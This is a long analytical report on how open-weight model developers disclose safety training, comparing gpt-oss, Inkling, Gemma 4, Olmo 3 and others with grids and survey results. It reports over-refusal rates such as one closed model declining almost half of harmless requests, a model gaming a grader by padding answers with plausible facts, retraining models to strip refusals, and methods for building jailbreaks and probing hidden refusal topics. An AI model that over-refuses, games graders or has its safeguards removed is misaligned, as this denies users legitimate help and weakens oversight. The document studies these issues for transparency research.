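A well-funded group could retrain the public weights and run the public tests, but it couldn't rerun OpenAI's private tests or examine OpenAI's own retrained models, which OpenAI sensibly didn't release.

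### Inkling: a release decision explained

Thinking Machines, the company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first foundation model, Inkling, in July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and handles text, images and audio. Like OpenAI, the company published its reasons for releasing the weights, but it also explained a good deal of its capability training, which OpenAI did not.

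Post-training began with examples from other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and then moved to reinforcement learning with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, according to Raschka. Thinking Machines goes into particular detail on teaching Inkling how confident to be. It asked the model to forecast real events whose outcomes were already known, and scored the forecasts with proper scoring rules, which give the best average score to an honest probability. The Brier score is one such rule:

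penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and a forecast of 1 has an average penalty of 0.30, so overconfidence costs the model. Thinking Machines also used one grader to check answers against a list of what they should contain and another to verify each factual claim online. It added the second because a model can exploit the first by filling its answers with plausible facts.

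Thinking Machines' launch post describes safety training in one sentence, which says the company trained Inkling "to an internal spec of safe model behavior". The company hasn't published the spec or described the prompts, the answers or the reward. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds only that it filtered data partly for safety and "applied mitigations". In *Inkling* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers.

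OpenAI describes its safety tests more fully than its training. These are its results on FORTRESS, a benchmark that pairs requests about weapons and violence with similar but harmless ones. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
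| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Thinking Machines reports errors on both harmful and harmless requests, which makes these scores easier to interpret than OpenAI's. Claude Fable 5 was the safest model on harmful requests but refused almost half of the harmless ones. Inkling did only slightly better than NVIDIA's Nemotron on harmful requests, but it refused fewer harmless ones. Inkling also did much better on harmful requests than Kimi K2.5, one of its teachers, so it probably didn't learn to refuse from that model alone. The table also includes a safety score for V4, which DeepSeek's own report lacks.

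Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains the company's decision to release Inkling. Four outside organisations tested the model before release: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. The company also retrained Inkling to comply with harmful requests, and says the result was no more dangerous than existing open models. This test was narrower than OpenAI's, because the company describes removing refusals but not adding skills in biology or hacking. It published no scores from the test to support its conclusion.

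The same document recommends releasing powerful models in stages, starting with monitored online access, then letting people fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and opening the weights only if the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines hardly applied this to Inkling, whose weights it released on launch day. It held back the weights of Inkling-Small for about two weeks while it finished testing. The company says it hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage.

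### No safety numbers for Gemma 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's newest open-weight report, gives less detail on safety testing than either of these. It covers models with up to 31 billion parameters and contains many pages of results on mathematics, coding, images, speech and long documents. Its safety section lists five kinds of content the models should not produce, such as hate speech and dangerous instructions. Google DeepMind says it filtered unsafe answers out of the post-training data and used "train-time mitigations", which it doesn't describe.

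The report claims "major improvements in every category of content safety" over earlier Gemma models and low rates of unjustified refusals, but gives no figures for either. It says the models were tested without external safety filters, which is the right way to test open-weight models. It includes no test of a maliciously retrained model, even though Wallace and colleagues had named the first Gemma report as an example of relying on refusal tests.

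Google DeepMind also says little about Gemma 4's capability post-training, and mostly refers readers to the previous generation. Gemma 4's documentation, like that of gpt-oss, therefore reveals little about either safety or capability training, but it lacks the safety results that set gpt-oss apart.

### The grid for gpt-oss and Inkling

For gpt-oss, the paper on deliberative alignment earns only "stated" for the reward and for who wrote the answers, because it covers earlier models.

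| Question | gpt-oss capability | gpt-oss safety | Inkling capability | Inkling safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour aimed at | Described: reasoning levels, tools | Described: harm categories, order of authority | Described: calibration, factual accuracy, agent work | Stated: unpublished spec |
| Prompts and their number | Stated: broad subjects | Stated: conflicting instructions, no totals | Stated: kinds of question, no totals | Not mentioned |
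| Who wrote or labelled the answers | Not mentioned | Stated: through an earlier paper | Described: open-weight teachers, automatic graders | Not mentioned |
| Method and stage | Stated: similar to o3 | Described: deliberative alignment in post-training | Described: fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Not mentioned |
| Reward | Not mentioned | Stated: through an earlier paper | Described: scoring rules, two graders | Not mentioned |
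| Adversarial testing | Described: causes of failed hacking attempts | Described: jailbreaks, malicious retraining, outside review | Described: a loophole in one grader | Described: four outside testers, retrained versions |
| Results with and without the training | Described: detailed final scores, no baseline | Described: scores by category, biology scores without refusals, no over-refusal rate | Described: detailed final scores, no baseline | Described: both error rates, no baseline |

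## Tülu, Olmo and Granite: reports that publish the safety data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the examples that teach its open-weight models to refuse. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines kept theirs private. In 2024 Ai2 released Tülu 3, a family of models it made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1, along with the training data and code. In 2025 it released Olmo 3, for which it also trained the base model and published the pre-training text. Anyone who wonders why Olmo declines a question about lock-picking can search the training files for similar questions and read the answers.

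### Three public datasets

Tülu 3's safety data came from three collections. Two of them, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, belong to a safety toolkit from Ai2. WildJailbreak has 262,000 training examples. To make it, researchers collected jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations, grouped them into about 5,700 clusters, and combined several tactics at a time into new attacks. The collection also contains harmless prompts. WildGuardMix has 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories. The third collection, CoCoNot, covers requests that a model should decline or question, for instance because they leave out necessary information.

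Tülu 3's main fine-tuning mixture has 939,000 examples, according to *tulu 3 datasets*, Ai2's list of the released files. Ai2 later reused the safety prompts for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 110,295 examples from the same three collections in the fine-tuning data for one version of that model. If Tülu 3 used about as many, safety examples made up roughly 12% of its mixture. The Olmo 3 count is close to the roughly 100,000 examples Meta used in its Llama 2 experiment.

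"Safety" covers more than harm in these collections. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 topics that the data trains Tülu 3 to decline. Sixteen concern harm, such as privacy violations and misinformation. The other 20 are requests that are incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or based on treating it as a person, such as asking it to share a dream. Most examples probably concern harm or harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply about 90% of the total. Still, a developer that disclosed only "110,000 safety examples" would mislead readers about what many of the refusals are for.

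### Leaving the safety data out

Ai2 also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 without the safety data and published the weights. The hosting company Featherless offers this model, and its page *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B SFT no safety data* (2024) dates it to December 2024. Anyone can run the same prompts on this version and the ordinary one to measure how the safety data changed how often the model answers harmful prompts and refuses harmless ones. Outsiders have to rely on Meta's own scores for its similar experiment with Llama 2.

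For Olmo 3, Ai2 tested how safety data affects other skills. It started with 100,000 reasoning examples, added up to 100,000 examples from one category, and trained a separate model on each combination. When that category was safety, the average over nine capability tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of the gain came from AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, which rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The score on one coding test fell from 35.4 to 31.7, and mathematics scores hardly changed.

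Safety data did worse in a second set of experiments, for models that answer without visible reasoning. It lowered the average score from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result among eight categories. Scores on the same coding test fell from 23.2 to 14.0, and scores on a test of following precise instructions fell from 61.7 to 56.0.

These figures probably overstate how much the safety data weakened the finished models' other skills, because safety examples made up nearly half of the data in the first experiment but only about 4% of the final reasoning mixture. The tables also omit safety scores, so Ettinger and colleagues don't show how much the data improved safety. DeepSeek's first R1 paper had the same gap.

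### New answers for a reasoning model

Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Ai2 published the data for every stage of both versions. The table shows the combined total for the three safety collections at each stage where they appear.

| Stage | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B, fine-tuning | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
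| Think, preference training | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Instruct, fine-tuning | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, preference training | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |

The share of fine-tuning data devoted to safety fell by more than half between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, mainly because Ai2 added so much other data. The mixture for Olmo 3 Think includes about 753,000 math examples, many of which repeat a prompt with a different solution.

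Ai2 reused Tülu 3's safety prompts for Think but had DeepSeek's R1 write new answers with reasoning, since the old answers had none. Ai2 then filtered out examples that were incomplete or repetitive, mentioned another developer's model, contained too many Chinese characters, or reflected Chinese political values. This removed only about 1% of the safety examples.

Ai2 ran the code answers against tests and checked whether the answers to precise instructions met the stated constraints. The published filtering table lists no removals from the safety collections at that stage. Ai2 therefore seems to have accepted nearly all of R1's safety answers without checking whether they were safe, although DeepSeek had rated R1's safety as only moderate. NVIDIA, by contrast, ran a moderation classifier over the safety answers for Nemotron 3 Super. Anyone can do the same with Olmo's safety answers, because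 they are public.

For each prompt in Olmo's preference training, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. Ai2 calls this delta learning, because Olmo learns from the difference in quality between the two. The method makes sense for mathematics, where the large model is much better, but it is less clearly right for harmful requests. If the small model refuses and the large one complies, the pair teaches Olmo to comply. For Instruct, Ai2 added pairs in which a GPT model picked the worst of several answers as the rejected one.

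Olmo's full disclosure thus lets readers trace some of its refusals to Qwen3, the model that wrote them, but Alibaba hasn't explained how Qwen3 learned to refuse.

### A safety gain without safety data

Ettinger and colleagues report a safety score after each stage of training:

| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
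| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The two Think 32B models differ only in their reinforcement learning. Ai2 stopped the first after 750 steps and later continued to 2,300, which raised the safety score by almost 15 points. In its commentary on the longer run, Ai2 discusses gains in mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, and calls most other results "largely unchanged", but doesn't mention the increase in safety.

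The gain is surprising because the reinforcement learning data has no safety category. It covers mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat. A Qwen3 model judged the chat answers, using instructions that Ai2 published. These list qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity but not harmlessness, though the model might still have marked down harmful answers. About 7,000 of the chat prompts also came from Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture, so some may have been safety prompts. Researchers could test both explanations with the released data.

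Instruct scored far higher than the first Think models on safety, even though both learned from the same three collections. The difference may come from the answers they were trained on. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs scored 63.6 on the same tests, close to Think's score after fine-tuning. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a new set of direct answers, in which Ai2 had replaced the output of older GPT models with GPT-4.1's. But the two versions differ in too many other ways to show that the answers caused the gap. A cleaner test would repeat Think's fine-tuning with a safer model's answers to the same safety prompts.

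The main results tables combine safety into a single score and don't give a separate rate for refusals of harmless requests. Readers can't tell from that score whether the longer run made Think better at spotting harmful requests or just more cautious. Ai2 released the weights from each stage and its evaluation code, so outsiders can measure false refusals themselves, but readers of Inkling's two columns of results don't have to.

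### What companies have published

IBM scored 95 out of 100 in Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, IBM's Granite 3.0 report explains the datasets and methods used for both pre-training and post-training. The Granite 3.0 models are small, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and are aimed at business users. A company choosing a model can learn a lot from a careful description of its data, but it would need the training examples themselves to repeat the training or check individual refusals.

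IBM also publishes results for its guard model in *Granite Guardian* (2024). The 8-billion-parameter version has an AUC of 0.940 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. This means it has a 94% chance of giving a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It also caught every jailbreak prompt in the set. As with Qwen3Guard, these results don't measure how well the main models refuse harmful requests. In Ai2's tests, the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 scored 74.3 on safety, compared with 87.6 for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B.

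The chip maker AMD has gone further than describing its data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) announces the release of a 16-billion-parameter model with weights from six stages of training, the data mixtures, the settings and the code. AMD used delta learning for its preference training. The release serves AMD's commercial interest by making it easier to train models on its chips. A company can therefore disclose fully, at least if it earns its money from something other than the model.

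AMD's headline score for the finished model averages tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, coding and chat, but not safety. Even a fully open release can give safety a minor place in the developer's own evaluation.

Non-profits have a practical advantage because they can plan for publication from the start. Ai2 excluded data with unclear or non-commercial licences, and dropped one set of prompts because of doubts about their origin. DeepSeek could hardly publish post-training data drawn from its users' messages. But a company could separate its safety data from its user data, or write synthetic examples that it can release. NVIDIA already publishes post-training data for coding, and Ai2 used 113,777 of those examples in Olmo 3 Think. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super report is less open about safety data.

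### Checking an audit against a known answer

Rager and colleagues used Tülu 3's data to test a method for finding the topics a model refuses to discuss. They wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and the model continued the list. For each new topic, they had the model write six requests for help and counted the topic as refused if the model declined at least half the time. They then used each refused topic as a starting point to find more.

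The published training data let the researchers count how many refused topics their method had missed. It found 30 of the 36 topics according to their results table, or 31 according to the abstract, while simply asking the model for its forbidden topics found 28. Both methods found all 16 topics concerned with harm, so Tülu 3 was not a very demanding test of the new method.

Because the researchers knew the answers, they also found a fault in an early version, which inserted each topic into a stock question, such as asking what the model thought of it. This worked for fraud but missed refusals that depend on how a request is worded, such as refusals of questions about the model's personal preferences. They fixed this by having the model write realistic requests first.

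They then applied the method to models whose safety data is undisclosed. In a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they found refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which direct questions had failed to reveal. Perplexity, an AI search company, had retrained that model to remove the censorship. The retrained model answered normally, but some of the political refusals returned in a compressed version that stored its weights less precisely. The method found 83% of topics in Tülu 3, which gives auditors one measured success rate to start from, though it may find a smaller share in other models.

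Other researchers have reused the training procedure itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how pre-training text about AI affects a model's later behaviour, followed Olmo 3's post-training procedure, with 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs but no reinforcement learning. This gave the study a realistic post-training recipe that others can inspect.

Companies reuse the safety data too. Alibaba could describe its Qwen3-4B-SafeRL experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it, partly because Ai2 had already published the prompts and one of the two judges.

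### What openness doesn't settle

Ai2's models are much smaller than the leading open-weight models. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro. Olmo 3.1 Think scored higher than Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size, on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9) but about ten points lower on GPQA's advanced science questions. Ai2's safety recipe may not suit a model with a trillion parameters, since the right mixture of safety data varied with model size even within Llama 3.

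Repeating the work also costs money, though less than the size of these projects suggests. Ai2 estimates that the original 32-billion-parameter Think model would cost about $2.75 million to train at market prices for computing. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days covered by that estimate. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model took 8 to 64 GPUs, which many university groups could manage.

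A published dataset can also be a poor one. Apertus, a Swiss model family, is fully open too, and its 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.1 on Ai2's safety tests. Qwen3-8B scored 78.4, although Alibaba disclosed far less about it. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scored 87.6, higher than both but slightly below the 91.1 of its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B. Ai2 ran these tests itself and may have chosen ones that suit its own data. Even so, the scores give little reason to treat openness as a sign of safer behaviour. Openness is useful because it lets outsiders look for the cause of a low score.

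The safety data could also be misused. The collections contain many jailbreak prompts, and someone could pair the harmful requests with compliant answers to train refusals out of a model. Featherless offers the Tülu 3 version trained without safety data for research and development "where unfiltered outputs may be desired", but this doesn't show that the model has caused harm. The studies that used Ai2's data provide little evidence either way because they didn't examine misuse. The added danger from this Tülu 3 version is probably small, since anyone with modest skills could already have fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to refuse less. That would be harder to claim for a version of a frontier model without safety training.

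The grid for Olmo 3 has far more "enough to repeat" grades for safety than that of any large developer's main model:

| Question | Olmo 3 capability | Olmo 3 safety |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour aimed at | Described: reasoning, tool use, concise chat | Described: topics visible in the public datasets |
| Prompts and their number | Enough to repeat: released data, counts by source | Enough to repeat: three public collections, exact counts |
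| Who wrote or labelled the answers | Enough to repeat: named models, released answers | Enough to repeat: named models, released answers |
| Method and stage | Enough to repeat: settings and code | Enough to repeat: fine-tuning, then preference training |
| Reward | Enough to repeat: automatic checks, judge's instructions | Enough to repeat: released preference pairs |
| Adversarial testing | Enough to repeat: public tools for finding leaked test questions | Stated: combined safety score only |
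| Results with and without the training | Enough to repeat: scores and weights after each stage | Described: one score per stage, no separate over-refusal rate |

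## How the reports compare, and what larger surveys count

Of the main models graded so far, only Ai2's Olmo 3 has enough published detail for another team to repeat most of its safety training. The table below compares its grades with those of nine other main models and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, Alibaba's small demonstration model. Each cell gives the capability grade, then the safety grade, on a scale of 0 (not mentioned), 1 (stated), 2 (described) and 3 (enough to repeat). A dash means capability training has no question-by-question grades. The R1 row uses the later of that model's two sets of grades.

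| Model | Behaviour | Prompts | Who wrote answers | Method | Reward | Adversarial tests | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 |
| Llama 4 (2025) | – / 1 | – / 1 | – / 1 | – / 1 | – / 0 | – / 1 | – / 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | – / 1 | – / 2 | – / 1 | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 | – / 2 |
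| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL (2025) | – / 2 | – / 3 | – / 3 | – / 2 | – / 3 | – / 2 | – / 3 |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| gpt-oss (2025) | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Inkling (2026) | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
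| Olmo 3 (2025) | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 2 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 would mostly score 2 for capability, and Llama 4 would score lower. The counts below exclude SafeRL because most Qwen3 users don't run it.

### Developers report scores more often than sources

Of the safety topics, developers covered results best. Seven of the ten main models earned at least "described" for results, six for the training method, five for adversarial testing, and four each for the target behaviour, the prompts and the reward. Only three (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) earned it for disclosing who wrote or labelled the answers.

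The high count for results slightly overstates how much the reports disclose, since several models received a 2 for detailed final scores with no baseline. Only the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 reports show in any detail how safety scores changed with the training.

The amount of detail developers give on each topic is almost the reverse of what readers need. Developers say the most about final scores, which outsiders could measure themselves, and the least about who labelled the examples, which outsiders can't learn from the weights.

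Six of the models have grades for both capability and safety training, giving 42 pairs of grades. The capability grade is higher in 26 pairs, the two are equal in 13, and the safety grade is higher in three. All three are for gpt-oss, and two of them are based on OpenAI's earlier paper about other models. OpenAI disclosed so little about gpt-oss's capability training that a brief mention of safety earned a higher grade.

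The gap between capability and safety disclosure is especially wide for the target behaviour. All six developers described which skills they were aiming for, but only OpenAI and Ai2 described which requests the model should refuse. The gap is just as wide for the reward (five models for capability, one for safety) and for adversarial testing (six for capability, two for safety), though the standard for adversarial testing was lower for capability. DeepSeek V4 scored a 2 for capability testing partly because DeepSeek's own staff reported careless mistakes.

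Only Alibaba, Z.ai and Ai2 described their capability prompts, so a general reluctance to discuss training data may partly explain why developers say little about safety prompts. It can't explain the missing refusal rules, since a developer can publish its rules without publishing any examples.

These are ten prominent models, not a random sample, and changing one or two grades would reorder the questions in the middle of the list. Three other surveys cover more models or companies, but each counts something different.

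### Five safeguards in ten popular models

Casper and colleagues looked for safeguards that could still help after someone has downloaded a model and can modify it. In October 2025 they ranked organisations by total downloads on Hugging Face, kept the top ten that had released a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that year, and took the most downloaded model from each. They checked the models' technical reports and model cards for five safeguards.

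| Safeguard | What it involves | Models with any mention, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data curation | Removing harmful material from training data | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Making harmful retraining harder | 0 |
| Tampering tests | Testing the model after hostile modification | 1 |
| Staged deployment | Widening access step by step before full release | 0 |
| Provenance tools | Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

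Out of 50 possible entries, 43 are therefore blank. IBM wrote a whole section on data curation for Granite 3.3, whereas Alibaba and Google wrote one to three sentences each for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The researchers also checked six image and video generators, most of them known for their use in deepfakes, and found only brief mentions of data curation for two of them.

The only tampering test in the count was OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines has since reported one for Inkling.

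Casper and colleagues left out ordinary refusal tuning, guard models and tests that only send prompts to a model, because these are not specific to open weights. Their survey therefore can't show whether a developer explained how its model learned to refuse. R1 has five blanks in the survey, even though DeepSeek described its safety reward model in *Nature*. GLM-4.5 also has five blanks, although Z.ai mentioned safety as a criterion for its annotators.

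Casper and colleagues note that some of the entries under data curation concern safety fine-tuning later in development, so fewer than six developers may have documented a filter on their pre-training text.

The amount of text also doesn't show whether a safeguard worked. OpenAI gets credit for a paragraph on filtering gpt-oss's data, although its own study suggested that part of this filtering did little. The zero for tamper-resistant training should not count heavily against developers, because they had little worth reporting. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attacked the best known defences, these held for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

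### Keywords in 500 model cards

Chae and colleagues covered far more models in less depth. They took the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched their model cards for safety-related words, using risk categories from NIST, the US standards agency. They also recorded each model's licence and any acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with a model.

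Of the 500 models, 498 had a model card and 425 had an explicit licence. Safety-specific fields appeared for 376 models (75.2%), but use policies appeared for only 106 (21.2%). The most common safety topic was information security, with keywords in 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256) and harmful bias (183).

These keyword counts don't distinguish tests from disclaimers. A card that warns of "biased output" may count the same as one that reports a careful bias test, and a developer could raise its count by writing that it had not tested for biological risks. Meta's cards were among the densest in keywords, but Llama 4's card earned no safety grade above "stated" in the grid.

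The researchers searched model cards, not technical reports, so they would have missed most of what Meta wrote about Llama 2's safety training and what DeepSeek wrote about R1's. Their method is better at capturing what someone would see when quickly checking a model before downloading it than everything the developer disclosed.

The figure for use policies depends heavily on whether Qwen's policy is counted. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the 500, so counting it would have raised the total from 21.2% to about 40%. Their decision is reasonable, since a policy that people never see when they download a model probably has little effect.

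About 96 of the 500 cards are for Qwen models, so the cards are not all independent choices. A single change to Alibaba's template could noticeably shift the overall result.

The finding on popularity is more robust. Chae and colleagues tried several ways of predicting the number of safety keywords from a model's downloads, and none explained even 1% of the variation. Some cards for the widely used DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models were sparse, and others were full.

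Alibaba is the clearest example of a popular developer whose model cards say little about safety. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. But Alibaba's Qwen cards mostly fell in the lower ranges for safety keywords, while Google's and Meta's cards had more. User demand evidently hasn't led Alibaba to write fuller cards.

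### One hundred indicators for 13 companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about a flagship model and about their practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators, each worth one point, ranging from the sources of training data to energy use and protection for whistleblowers. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores.

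The average score was about 41 out of 100. The five companies with open-weight flagship models scored somewhat higher on average than the eight with closed ones. Of those five, IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells to businesses, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with how a model learns to refuse. The most relevant ones fall into three groups. The four capability indicators cover which skills the developer trained for, how the model scored, whether others can repeat the tests, and whether test questions appeared in the training data. The five risk indicators require a list of risks, test results, code to repeat the tests, and details of contractors and of outsiders who tested the model before release. The five mitigation indicators cover the safety measures used in post-training, which risk each one addresses,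 whether it worked, whether others can repeat that test, and how the company protects its weights from theft.

These are the points that seven of the companies earned:

| Company and model | Capabilities (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
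| OpenAI, o3 (closed) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 (closed) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned half the points for capabilities but at most one of five for risks and for mitigations. OpenAI shows the opposite pattern, as it did for gpt-oss. The groups of indicators aren't equally hard, so equal scores for capabilities and risks would not mean quite the same thing. But the contrast between companies is hard to dismiss, since all were scored on the same indicators.

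Of the 13 companies, 12 published capability results. Only four published risk results when they released their models: AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Three disclosed how well their mitigations worked, and none published the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests.

### What one point can hide

The individual company reports show that a company can earn a point with very little text. In its report on DeepSeek, Stanford CRFM gave R1 its one point for mitigations based on a short passage in the January 2025 preprint about the last stage of reinforcement learning. It gave DeepSeek no points for linking this training to particular risks or for measuring its effect.

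A company must publish its risk test results from before and after the safety training to earn the point for effect. This requirement is very close to the last question in the comparison grid. Stanford CRFM gives the example of an invented developer whose safety training cuts the success rate of cybersecurity attacks from 0.56 to 0.10. R1's results in *Nature* included few baselines of that kind.

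DeepSeek also got no point for testing risks, although the *Nature* supplement contains pages of safety tests. The index counts only results that a company publishes when it releases the model, and DeepSeek published these about eight months later. The comparison grid also counts results published later. Both rules are defensible, but the index better reflects what people knew when they first downloaded R1.

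Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives Alibaba a point for naming six kinds of skill it trained Qwen3 for, including reasoning, tool use and following formats, but none for listing risks, because it found only scattered references to safety.

The index is less informative about post-training data. Three indicators cover new data made by people: where it came from, what instructions the workers received, and how the company treated and paid them. Two more cover the sources and purpose of synthetic data. DeepSeek earned both points for synthetic data and none for human data. These indicators don't separate safety examples from other data, so a company could earn all five points by describing its mathematics data without disclosing who wrote the refusals.

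For red-teaming, Wan and colleagues asked companies to name their outside testers and give figures on their contractors, and five companies disclosed whom they had contracted to evaluate risks. No indicator covers which attacks the testers tried or what the developer changed afterwards. Meta would therefore earn little extra credit for the detail in its account of red-teaming Llama 2, which gives success rates over several rounds.

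Similar total scores can also hide differences in what companies disclose. OpenAI scored 35 and DeepSeek 32, but DeepSeek disclosed more about its model's structure and the computing behind it, while OpenAI disclosed more about risks and safety measures. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* for reporting capability, safety behaviour and disclosure separately instead of merging them into one safety score. There is a good case for splitting the disclosure score too.

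A larger limitation for open-weight models is that Wan and colleagues scored each company on one flagship model. The flagships for OpenAI (o3), Google (Gemini 2.5), Mistral (Medium 3) and Amazon (Nova Premier) were all closed, so the scores don't cover gpt-oss or Gemma. Wan and colleagues also excluded non-profits such as Ai2. NVIDIA declined to take part, and Zhipu AI, the maker of GLM, didn't respond.

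The index also exaggerates how much transparency has fallen. Its average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

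Meta's score fell by 29 points, too much to be explained mainly by the new indicators, since Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost only two to six points. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI points to the lack of a technical report for Llama 4. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta went from first in 2023 to last in 2025.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so the index doesn't yet cover DeepSeek V4, Inkling or Meta's Muse models.

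### Country, size, business model or habit

Disclosure seems to vary somewhat by country. In the survey by Casper and colleagues, all five American developers mentioned safe data curation, but only one of the five Asian developers did. In the index, American companies other than IBM averaged 36.5, and the two Chinese companies averaged 29. DeepSeek and Alibaba also got the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators, making them one of the two most similar pairs. Wan and colleagues caution that their indicators may reflect American assumptions, for instance about how companies and governments work together.

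The grid shows much less of a national divide. For models released since 2025, American companies averaged two safety answers per model that were at least "described" (none for Llama 4, two for Inkling and four for gpt-oss). Chinese companies averaged 1.75 (none for V4 or Qwen3, two for GLM-4.5 and five for R1). That difference is not meaningful with so few models, and it is smaller than the difference between DeepSeek's own V4 and R1.

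A model's size is a poor guide to how much its developer discloses about safety training. Meta described every part of Llama 3's safety training, including that of the 405-billion-parameter version, and DeepSeek described much of the safety training for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Olmo 3 has at most 32 billion parameters and came with the most detail of any main model, but Alibaba described none of the safety training for Qwen3, which includes models as small as 0.6 billion parameters.

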